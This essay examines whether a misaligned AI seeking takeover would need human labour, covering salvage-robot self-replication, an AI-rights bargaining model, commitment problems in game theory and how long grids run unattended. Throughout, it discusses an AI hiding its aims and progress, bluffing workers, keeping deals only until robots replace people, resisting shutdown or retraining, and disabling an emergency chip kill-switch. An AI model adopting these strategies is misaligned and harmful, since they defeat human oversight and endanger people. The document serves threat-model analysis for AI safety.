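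*Resources for Part II*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any detailed path soon becomes unlikely, even if each step is plausible. Another page there, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose a slow and comprehensible path. Sable could instead have improved itself straight to superintelligence, which would have skipped the period in which it gathers helpers and spreads the disease. They therefore see the use of human workers as one possible route among many, and think the ending would be the same without it.

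### If people knew whom they were working for

Hardly anyone in either story knows what the AI intends. The builders in the special economic zones think they are working for their country or for money, and the patients think Sable is trying to save them. Both AIs can therefore rely on ordinary motives, though their task would be harder if people found out.

*Liberty by Design*, an essay on how automation could make tyranny easier, argues that companies, governments and armies all need human labor, so they fail if the people in them choose to leave. It says most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. Leaders who depend on people can do only what those people will tolerate, and an AI that depended on people would face the same limit.

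The limit is tighter when the AI needs more people, a point Cotra and Lee also discuss. Cotra worries most about a future in which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then manage with a few it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Karnofsky's idea of honest promises fits this case, since some people would knowingly serve an AI in return for a good position under its rule. It is much harder to believe that the tens of millions of people Cotra guesses AI needs today would do the same.

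The workers are also spread out. In the Cotra and Lee conversation, Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them. Nobody can do these jobs from another city, so an AI could not bring all the people it needed into one guarded area. Even the special economic zones in AI 2027 grow faster by trading with the human economy around them. People outside the zones could slow the AI by refusing to sell to it.

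This arrangement could be fragile. Suppose an AI relies on 100 irreplaceable sites, each with a 1 percent chance of shutting down in a given year because its workers refuse to continue. The chance that all 100 stay open is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would improve these odds. But the calculation also assumes that refusals are independent, and news of an AI takeover would reach many sites at once.

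However, knowing the truth would not be enough to make people stop. They would have to act together, and some would be cutting off their own electricity. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which might make it harder for people to coordinate and resist. An AI that ruled directly could use the same influence. The cameras it used to guide its workers would also show it who was organizing them.

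People might not find out in time, either. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but in Cold Takes he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, which break out quickly, despite warning signs, when one side sees its chance. A worker who knew that an AI had designed the factory and was giving the orders would still need evidence of what the AI meant to do later, because honest companies might run their factories the same way.

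The view is therefore strongest for an AI that hides its aims and pays well, and weakest for one that rules openly while it still needs millions of people in many countries. An AI that understood this would try to keep its workers content until it had enough robots to replace them. In AI 2027, people eventually see that the AIs could overpower them, but by then it is 2029 and people do hardly any work that they could refuse to do.

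## The view that a few robots and salvaged parts would be enough

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, thinks an AI could manage without human workers much sooner than most people expect. If everyone died, the AI would still have a world full of cars, solar panels and computer chips. With a few robots, it could use these to keep itself running while it rebuilt industry, however long that took.

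In his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes answers the murder-suicide objection by arguing that AIs could wipe out humanity and get back to running the world "after very little prep work".

He explained how in a discussion of the essay. In his scenario, everyone on Earth dies at once, and one AI survives. It is as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a solar-powered chip, and controls two robots remotely. The robots search for more chips and solar panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair each other when they break. Byrnes had already described a version with a single robot in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). That robot builds a "janky" second one from old car parts, and the two become four and then eight.

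### From two robots to two thousand

Byrnes doesn't say how long each doubling would take. Suppose a robot needs six months to build another, including time spent collecting parts. The two robots would become eight after one year, 32 after two and 2,048 after five. If nothing ran short, there would be about two million after ten.

These numbers depend heavily on the *robot doubling time*. If it were a year, there would be only 64 robots after five years. Forethought guesses that robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology, but it assumes they have working factories to support them. It doubts that individual robots could copy themselves, and expects whole sets of factories to do it together.

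Salvage would let the robots skip some of this work, because people have already made many of the parts. Damon Binder points out in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a humanoid robot uses parts similar to a car's, such as motors, batteries and sensors. The robots would still have to adapt these parts. A car's window motor isn't designed to move a finger, for example, and a robot that had to make new gears for every joint might need years rather than months.

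The robots also have to build their replacements before they wear out. A skeptic in an online debate about this scenario suspects that each generation would be less reliable and less dexterous than the one before. If the original robots lasted 24 months and each new generation lasted only 70 percent as long as the last, the fourth generation of copies would break down after less than six months, before it had built any successors. This decline isn't inevitable, since people have often used crude tools to make better ones, and the AI could improve its designs. But it would have to learn to do this while it had few robots to spare.

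With only two robots, bad luck could end the project. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of breaking beyond repair before it finishes a copy, the chance of losing both is 9 percent. With ten robots, the chance of losing them all falls to about six in a million. But accidents aren't always independent, since a flood could destroy every robot at one site. Byrnes expects that a real AI would have many of these small outposts, spread around the world.

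### How much hardware the AI would need

The thought experiment gives each copy of the AI a single chip. In January 2023, Byrnes thought there was a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that researchers have had about three years to make the software efficient.

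In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that signals pass through the human brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at most about 10¹⁴ times a second. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each signal with one calculation, it needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes also guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024 he decided 100 gigabytes was a safer limit, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept his original probabilities. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI with 100 gigabytes of knowledge could load only part of it at a time. Byrnes thinks people have a similar limit, which is why a friend sometimes has to remind them of something they know.

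Other estimates are far higher. One commenter argues that the card would spend most of its time moving data in and out of memory, and that an AI with as many connections as the brain would need about 100 cards. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, equal to about 3,600 cards. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high.

He accepts that his story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it in real time. The table shows why, assuming that each GPU draws 450 watts day and night and that a 400-watt solar panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day. It leaves out batteries and the power the robots themselves use.

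| GPUs per robot | Where the number comes from | Solar panels per robot | GPUs for 2,048 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Byrnes's estimate | 7 | 2,048 |
| 100 | A commenter's estimate | about 700 | about 200,000 |
| 3,600 | Metaculus median | about 24,000 | about 7 million |
| 10,000 | Byrnes's example of failure | about 68,000 | about 20 million |

Even on Byrnes's estimate, one panel would run the AI for only about three and a half hours a day, but this is a minor problem because the robots could collect six more. At 100 GPUs per robot, each robot would have to install about four panels a day to have enough power for its first copy six months later, which would be hard but possible. At 10,000 GPUs, it would have to install about 370 panels and 55 GPUs a day while also building the new robot. Byrnes notes that one AI might control several robots and leave routine movements to simpler software,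 which would reduce these numbers, but perhaps not enough.

The leading models of 2026 need much more than a gaming PC, but probably far fewer than 10,000 accelerators per copy. They run in data centers, usually on several linked accelerators because they are too large for one. Companies rarely publish their models' sizes, but GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Byrnes guesses that it would take up 100 gigabytes even after compression, more than the combined memory of four RTX 4090s. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests that forecasters start by assuming that an AI that could replace a remote worker would run on one H100, a data center GPU, though this is an illustration and not a measurement.

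If a copy of the AI needed ten accelerators, the robots could probably still find enough chips and panels. But the AI would have to control them through months of unfamiliar repair work, which might take more computing power than a conversation does.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI, will never reach the level he is describing. He expects a more brain-like AI to replace them, one so efficient that developers could even train it on a single gaming GPU. The world's existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. But if language models reach that level first, an early version might be much too inefficient to run on a few solar panels.

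### The argument about power

In the discussion of the 2025 essay, a critic argued that robots, chips and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes asked what would break, and said that solar panels can work for 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust.

The critic answered that power stations would fail and the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. The evidence for this was two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Much better data exist on how long grids run unattended, but Byrnes's argument didn't depend on them, because he had given the AI a solar panel so that it wouldn't rely on the grid.

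He admitted that many home solar systems switch themselves off when the grid goes down. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, so an AI as capable as von Neumann should manage it too. The critic then admitted missing the assumption about solar power, and agreed that under it an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

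This concession applies only to an AI that already runs off the grid, on very little hardware, with robots that can do the work. An AI in a large data center would lose power if the grid failed, unless it had its own power plant. It couldn't simply switch to salvaged solar panels, because it might need tens of thousands of them to run at all.

Earlier in the exchange, the critic had guessed that AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years of rebuilding before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone.

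With a delay that long, the AI would run out of chips. If half of them failed every 30 years, only about a million of a billion salvaged chips would still work after 300 years, and none would after 3,000. The AI would therefore have to start making its own chips within a few centuries.

Byrnes thinks an AI could do this with a much simpler industry than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap rather than simple. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons. It is too slow for mass production, but he believes the machines are far easier to build than the most advanced ones in use. An AI with plenty of time could fill enormous warehouses with millions of them. It would then need a workforce far larger than two robots in a scrapyard to build and maintain them.

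### Why ten thousand robots might struggle

A contributor to another online debate took a position between Byrnes and his critic. This contributor thinks an AI could survive without people, but only if it had at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as humans. These would not be very hard to acquire once AI and robots were common in the economy, but robots at the time of the debate weren't good enough.

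The contributor imagined being uploaded to any computer in the world after everyone had died, with control of any 10,000 existing robots. Even then, it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

If Byrnes's two robots doubled in number every six months, there would be about 2,000 after five years, or a fifth of ten thousand. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the robots can do. A welding arm bolted to the floor of a car factory can't fetch its own spare parts, and thousands of such arms might be less useful than 30 robots that could climb a ladder and change a fuse.

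Others in the debate found this too pessimistic. One asked why so many robots would all break beyond repair within a few years. Another replied that the AI would have a whole planet's equipment, not a desert island's, and that billions of chips might still work a century later. A further suggestion was that the AI would improve its software so quickly that it could soon do far more with the chips it had. Someone countered that making new chips would require maintaining the supply of ultrapure water and silicon as well as the fabs.

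These replies are more convincing about survival than about growth. An AI could keep some copies running by taking apart a hundred machines to repair one, but it couldn't keep multiplying that way. Even Lee accepts part of the argument for survival. He told Cotra that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He thinks a whole AI-run society would need far more bodies, but a small outpost living on salvage might not.

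The size of the base also affects whether people could make a takeover harder by limiting the number and abilities of robots, as the contributor suggested. Such limits might work if an AI needed a robot factory and dozens of excellent robots. If Byrnes is right that a handful of crude robots would be enough, the limits would have to be so strict that no country would be likely to accept them.

### What people have already done

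Several steps in Byrnes's story are ordinary engineering. People run equipment on solar power far from any grid, and they move used GPUs from one computer to another. The Autopian's *I Went Crazy During Covid Turning a Cheap RC Car* describes how its writer turned a toy car into a solar-powered rover for the Australian outback, using parts that included a five-dollar webcam from a pawn shop. But the writer controlled the rover over the mobile phone network, which would soon stop working without people. An AI would need its own radio links, or computing hardware small enough for each robot to carry.

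Byrnes adds that students have built a remotely operated robot for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, although it has no fingers. This is good evidence that crude robots can do useful work under intelligent control, but weaker evidence that robots could build other robots, because the students had human hands, a workshop and deliveries of new parts.

Researchers have made some progress in getting robots to build things from scrap. Segarra (2019) reported in *Georgia Tech's Robot MacGyver Can Fashion Tools From Spare Parts* that a university laboratory was programming robots to combine materials into new tools and to work out which tool a situation called for. But a simple tool has no motors, sensors or wiring, so a robot that could make one would still be very far from copying itself.

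The biggest untested step in the early part of the story is a robot using scrap to build another robot that can do the same. Researchers could test this without an advanced AI by having human engineers remotely operate a robot in a scrapyard, with no people on site, and timing how long they take to produce a working copy. If they managed it in six months, the doubling time in the example would look realistic for an AI of similar ability. If they were still failing after several years, a cleverer operator might not help much, and the AI would probably have to start with better robots.

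Byrnes's other two important claims are much harder to test. Nobody can yet measure how much hardware a brain-like AI would need, because nobody has built one. There is also no entire chip industry that a small population of robots could build and run, although electron-beam machines exist.

### Machines that grow

An AI might not have to rely on ordinary robots. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra describes superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in biological laboratories, which would lead to small, partly biological machines that could reproduce themselves. Because this research begins with human helpers, it would not help an AI whose workers had all just died, unless the AI had already finished the research or had robots that could continue it.

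Very small machines might multiply extremely fast. Forethought notes that some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks. A machine that doubled every three days would double ten times in a month, while the robots in the scrapyard would need five years to do the same.

But bacteria and fruit flies only make more of themselves. The machines would also have to build power supplies and computers, or build other machines that could. Forethought suggests that the machines might have something like an instinct to stop reproducing and start building, or might take instructions from an AI. Byrnes argues that, since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats from materials as common as plants and oxygen. The existence of brains proves that such devices are physically possible, but not how long it would take to design one.

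Lee thinks it could take decades, because living things can do much that engineers don't know how to copy. A cut finger heals, for example, and he doubts that conventional manufacturing can produce a material that does the same. He compares the problem to flight, where airplanes are better than birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks that enough capable AIs would probably find a solution, but that they might have to develop an entirely different kind of technology first.

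Neither Cotra nor Lee bases these expectations on a detailed design. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard particular inventions would be. It considers the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence. It wants researchers to choose a specific machine, state how many AIs would work on it and with what equipment, and then estimate how long they would take.

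Engineers have sometimes shown that a machine was possible long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He had an equation and known fuels to put into it. Cotra's machines don't yet have even a rough design to check this way, so there is little basis for confidence that they would take decades or that they would take only months.

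## The view that mutual need allows a bargain

An AI that couldn't manage with salvaged robots could trade with people for their labor instead of tricking or forcing them into working for it. People would keep running the power plants and fabs, and the AI would keep supplying things they want, such as medicines and new technology. Each side would have something the other lacked, so both could do better by trading than by fighting.

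In AI 2027, AIs also pay people well, then kill them when robots can do the work. Anyone who hopes for a lasting bargain has to explain why an AI would keep its side as it came to need people less.

### From mutual attack to trade

The most detailed case for a bargain is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher. It starts from the fact that an AI is legally the property of the company that made it. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, since an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to strike first. People can foresee this, which gives them another reason to switch it off.

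Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

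Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help either, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because honoring it would burden people and the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

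They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

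This result depends on both sides caring about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counted for 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300, and attacking would still yield more. The same holds if each exchange carries a 1 percent risk of being the last. An AI that expected to replace its workers in ten years would count only ten years of trade.

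Even when both sides are patient, trade isn't the only stable outcome. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Paying for work they could have had for free would show that people meant to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could expect to keep living beside each other, and neither was close to building machines that could do all of the other's work, as an AI might be.

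### Comparative advantage

For trade to continue, people must have something to sell. People are now better than robots at much physical work, but Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last very long. They argue that an AI might still hire people after it had become better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on how much other work each side gives up to do a job.

Suppose an AI is short of accelerators. In an hour, one accelerator can do research worth $100 or control a robot that repairs four server racks. A person can do research worth $1 in an hour or repair one rack. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up $25 of research for each rack it repairs, while the person gives up only $1. Any wage between $1 and $25 a rack therefore leaves both better off. At $10, the AI gains $15 and the person gains $9.

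A more capable AI might even pay people more for repairs. If its research were worth $1,000 an hour, spending 15 minutes repairing a rack would cost it $250 in lost research, so it would have a stronger reason to leave the racks to people.

Better robots have the opposite effect. If an accelerator could do $100 of research or control 50 repairs in an hour, each repair would cost the AI only $2, so it would pay a person no more than that for one. The person would still have a comparative advantage, so some wage would benefit both sides, but that doesn't guarantee a wage the person could live on. Someone who did one repair an hour would earn at most $2, which isn't enough if they need $5 an hour for food and housing.

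The argument from mutual need also doesn't show that an AI would choose to trade with people rather than take their resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Suppose an hour of a worker's labor is worth $25 to the AI, but the energy that supports the worker for that hour could power extra research worth $40. Hiring the worker at $10 gains the AI only $15, so it would do better to take the energy, unless people could impose large enough losses on it for doing so.

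Salib and Goldstein expect a very capable AI to overcome such shortages, perhaps by developing fusion power. It might then be short only of advanced chips, which people don't need to survive. This is possible, but an AI that kept multiplying could use up the new energy too.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that the reason isn't that ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for smoke inside walls, or leave the house when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge.

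People don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them. An ant may also be unable to remember an agreement five minutes later. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Grace concludes that people might not easily become useless to AI, even if it took all power from them. Less encouragingly, she also notes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas people can't do many of the things ants can.

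She is right that weakness alone doesn't make trade pointless. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side may still prefer force. Slaveholders, for example, could talk to the people they enslaved, which made it easier to give them orders.

Communication doesn't produce trust. Salib and Goldstein describe a buyer and a seller who would both gain from an exchange but would each gain more by cheating. Without an enforceable contract, neither goes first, so the sale never happens even though they understand each other perfectly. Unlike an ant, an AI would know what a promise is, but it might still break one when that became profitable.

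### How the two sides might divide the gains

The terms of a bargain depend on each side's *outside option*, which is what it gets without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains. In its simplest form, each side receives the value of its outside option, and the two split the rest equally.

Suppose people and an AI can produce 100 units of value a year by working together. Without a deal, people would produce 20 units on their own, and the AI would have nothing because nobody would run its power plants. Cooperation therefore adds 80 units. Each side receives half of this, so people get 20 + 40 = 60 and the AI gets 40.

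Now suppose robots improve until the AI could produce 70 units without people. Cooperation adds only 10 units to what the two sides could get separately, and people receive 20 + 5 = 25. They may be doing the same work as before, but the AI would now lose little if they stopped.

| AI's outside option | Gain from cooperating | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
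| 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

People get half a unit less for each one-unit rise in the AI's outside option. When that option reaches 80, a bargain leaves no gain to share, and above 80 the AI does better alone.

Nash derived his rule from conditions he thought a reasonable settlement should meet, so it isn't a forecast. It also treats the two sides as equally good bargainers. If the AI could hold out for three-quarters of the gain, people would get 40 at the start instead of 60.

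An AI could also use the threat of force to get a better deal without fighting, by making people's outside option worse. If it could threaten their electricity and food supplies so that they would have nothing without a deal, their share in the third row would fall from 25 to 15.

The example assumes that the AI has goals of its own. An AI that only followed instructions would have nothing to bargain for, and its share would go to the company or government that controlled it. People might then lose bargaining power in the same way, but against other people instead of an AI.

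The example also treats people as one party. Salib and Goldstein do the same, borrowing the method from models of war between countries. A real AI would need particular workers, who could make their own deals and leave everyone else with nothing. The AI side might be divided too. Many copies of one AI with identical goals could act together, but several AIs with different goals might compete for the same electricians and drive up their pay.

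### Why the terms might not last

People would want terms that lasted after the AI came to need them less. Suppose its need falls after five years, and it has signed a contract to give people 60 units a year for 30 years. In the sixth year, the AI would get 40 units by keeping the contract and 70 by walking away. It demands new terms, and people accept 25 units a year because they would get only 20 without a deal. Over the 30 years they receive 5 × 60 + 25 × 25 = 925 units, instead of the 1,800 in the contract.

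This is a *commitment problem*, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea to explain why countries fight when war harms both. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* compares this puzzle to that of strikes, which also leave both sides worse off than an early settlement would.

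Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that a settlement better than war for both sides should nearly always exist, but that they may have nobody to enforce it. A declining country might then attack a rising one while it still can, because it fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. This can happen even if the declining country doesn't expect an invasion and neither country misjudges the other's intentions.

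In the example, people would still sign, even though the AI's broken promise makes the bargain much worse for them. If they refused to deal with the AI, they would have 20 units a year, or 600 over 30 years, which is less than 925.

The result would change if the AI could take everything after five years. Even if it gave people all 100 units each year until then, they would receive only 500. They would do better to refuse and keep their 600, perhaps by switching the AI off while they could. Yet a contract that both sides kept would give people 1,800 units and the AI 1,200.

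In Fearon's model, the declining side will attack if *δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*. Here *p₁* is the rising side's chance of winning a war now, *p₂* is its chance in the next period, and *c* is what the war would cost the declining side. The discount factor *δ* is how much each period counts compared with the one before it. If *δ* is 0.9 and the rising side's chance of winning jumps from 20 to 80 percent, the declining side will attack unless war would cost it more than five times the value of everything in dispute.

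If the chance rises only from 20 to 22 percent, the left side is slightly below zero, so there is no attack. The rising side could reach 80 percent in 30 such steps without provoking one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that had seemed to have separate causes. Slow progress in robotics would therefore make peace easier to keep than a sudden breakthrough would. People's share would still decline, but more gradually.

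Repeated trade may not prevent betrayal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a duel. However long they expect to be neighbors, neither can punish a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. Salib and Goldstein could reply that, in their model, a long future of trade is worth more than a successful attack, so neither side is tempted to attack. The two arguments differ over how much a side would gain from betrayal, which for an AI depends on how valuable human work remains.

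### Why an AI would wait

A binding 30-year contract on the original terms would give the AI 40 units a year, or 1,200 in total. If it made a new deal each year instead, it would get 40 units in each of the first five years and 75 in each of the next 25, or 2,075 in total. So it would prefer not to bind itself even if it could. People might change its mind by threatening to stop work immediately, which would leave it with nothing, but they would have to do so while it still needed them.

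The AI would have little reason to fight during those years. It could accept generous terms, keep every promise and spend its earnings on robots. An AI that planned to abandon people later would therefore behave much like one that never would. Years of honest trade would be weak evidence that it would last, but might persuade people to let the AI have the robots.

People might not notice when their position had weakened, either. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. An AI with no robots could falsely claim that its outside option was 70 to get people to settle for 25. If people suspected a bluff, they might insist on 60 even when the claim was true. The AI would then walk away, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

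An AI might also hide its progress so that people wouldn't switch it off in alarm. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights because people need to be able to judge what AIs can do.

### Could anything make the terms last?

An AI that can't credibly promise to pay later could pay in advance. Fearon notes that a rising country may have a reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so could prevent an attack. In the example, though, people lose 35 units a year for 25 years under the new terms, or 875 in total. The AI's whole share during the first five years is only 200, so it couldn't cover that loss from its earnings.

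The AI would have to give people something of lasting value. It might later take back land or a factory, but knowledge is safer, since people who had learned to make a vaccine would still know how. The most useful gifts would leave people better off if the bargain failed, such as power plants that the AI couldn't disable or defenses against cyberattacks. But these gifts would weaken the AI's future position, so it would probably offer them only if it feared that people would otherwise stop it.

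People would also have to be careful about what they gave the AI in return. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that, according to Fearon, both sides had clearly wanted to avoid. A robot factory would be a much more dangerous concession than an island, because it would directly reduce the AI's need for people.

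Another possible remedy is law. Once an AI owns property and can trade, a court can fine it or ban it from certain markets. Salib and Goldstein would also require AIs to report how they use computing power, and forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Such rules could prevent a lot of ordinary cheating. But courts depend on police and officials who can act against whoever loses, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts.

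The AI would have to trust people as well, since a legislature could repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries benefit from trade with foreign companies and so enforce those companies' contracts, even though the companies have no vote there. This is a good reason to expect the AI's rights to last while both sides benefit, but it does not protect people once the AI no longer needs them.

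Legal rights might even make the eventual conflict worse. An AI could use its earnings to become far more powerful, and people could then lose a fight they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because their model makes conflict almost certain if AIs have no rights. Someone who thinks people could keep control of AI without offering it anything has much less reason to accept the risk.

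People could also reserve some essential tasks for themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest a rule against AIs getting better at specific tasks that the AIs value and humans do best. If this rule kept the AI's outside option at 20, people would continue to get 50 units a year. This remedy deals most directly with the cause of the problem, which is that the AI stops needing people.

Reserving tasks for humans would also be hard to maintain. Companies would have to keep paying people for work that machines could do more cheaply, and a single country that allowed the machines could undermine the rule everywhere else. The AI might find a way to do without the reserved task, or learn it by watching the people who do it. If only a few jobs were reserved, the AI could concentrate on controlling a small number of workers, which is what worries Cotra most. Reserving many jobs would be safer but much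 more expensive.

Salib and Goldstein also consider reducing what an AI would gain from a takeover, using a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. If the system reduced the AI's outside option from 70 to 40, people's share would rise from 25 to 40. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before breaking the deal. The threat would also be weak if the AI already had enough working chips to last until it could build new factories.

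## How long data centers and power plants run without people

An AI with plenty of working chips might have years to replace its human workers, or only days, depending on what else fails first. Nobody has tested how long a data center and its power plant would run without people, but engineers have measured many of the parts separately, which is enough for a rough estimate.

The estimate assumes that the AI can do anything a person could do through a computer, such as restarting a server or opening a motorized valve, but that nobody is on site to touch the equipment. An AI without access to the control systems would usually have less time.

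### The electric grid

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so supply must match demand from second to second. The generators turn in step and produce current that alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. Devices on the turbines correct small differences within seconds, and the grid operator's computers adjust the output of selected plants over the next few minutes. Dispatchers handle larger changes, such as the evening peak, by forecasting them and ordering plants to start hours ahead.

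Because so much of the grid's control is automatic, the power might stay on for hours after the dispatchers left. The grid would be in danger once demand changed by more than the running plants could follow, perhaps the next morning. An AI could take over much of the dispatchers' work, which they do mostly on screens and by telephone, but it couldn't remove a fallen tree from a power line or replace a burnt-out transformer.

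How long power plants keep running also depends on why the workers are absent. In a strike, customers would use about as much electricity as usual. If everyone died at once, factories and trains would stop, and some power plants would disconnect to prevent damage from the surplus power.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows how fast a grid can fail. At about 12:33 p.m., with the voltage already rising, several power plants in southern Spain disconnected. This pushed the voltage higher, which made more plants disconnect. Both countries' grids collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that a chain of excessive voltages caused the blackout. The control rooms were fully staffed, but the collapse happened too quickly for operators to intervene.

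People mattered much more in the recovery. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators can't just switch a grid back on after a blackout. The Spanish operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply (a *black start*). Portugal began with one hydroelectric plant and one gas plant. Operators then reconnected the network piece by piece, adding only as many customers at each step as the running plants could serve. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

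An AI could do much of this switching remotely, but only while the backup batteries at substations and communication sites last, which is usually hours rather than days. If the blackout covered the whole continent, no neighboring grid would be working to supply the first power for a restart.

### Fuel and inspections

Even with a stable grid, power plants would stop one by one. Gas plants, which produce about two-fifths of US electricity, keep almost no gas on site. Pressurized pipelines hold some in reserve, but wells and compressor stations have to keep refilling them. Many of these run by remote control, so the supply might last for days or months before a fault stopped it.

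Gas turbines would probably outlast the gas supply. On a common schedule, mechanics inspect the hottest parts of a large turbine after about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running, and overhaul the whole machine after 48,000. Some models need their burners checked after about 8,000 hours, or eleven months. An AI could skip this maintenance, but the risk of a breakdown it couldn't repair would grow.

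An unattended coal plant could run out of fuel even with two months' supply or more in the yard, which many plants have. Workers with bulldozers push the coal onto the conveyors, and the bunkers next to the boiler hold only enough for about a day.

A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, longer than any other plant that uses fuel. However, it shuts itself down when its instruments detect something abnormal, as they normally would in a grid failure, and staff would then have to restart it. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so if the grid is down, diesel generators have to power the cooling pumps. US plants typically store about a week of diesel, and an AI that let it run out might contaminate the surrounding area.

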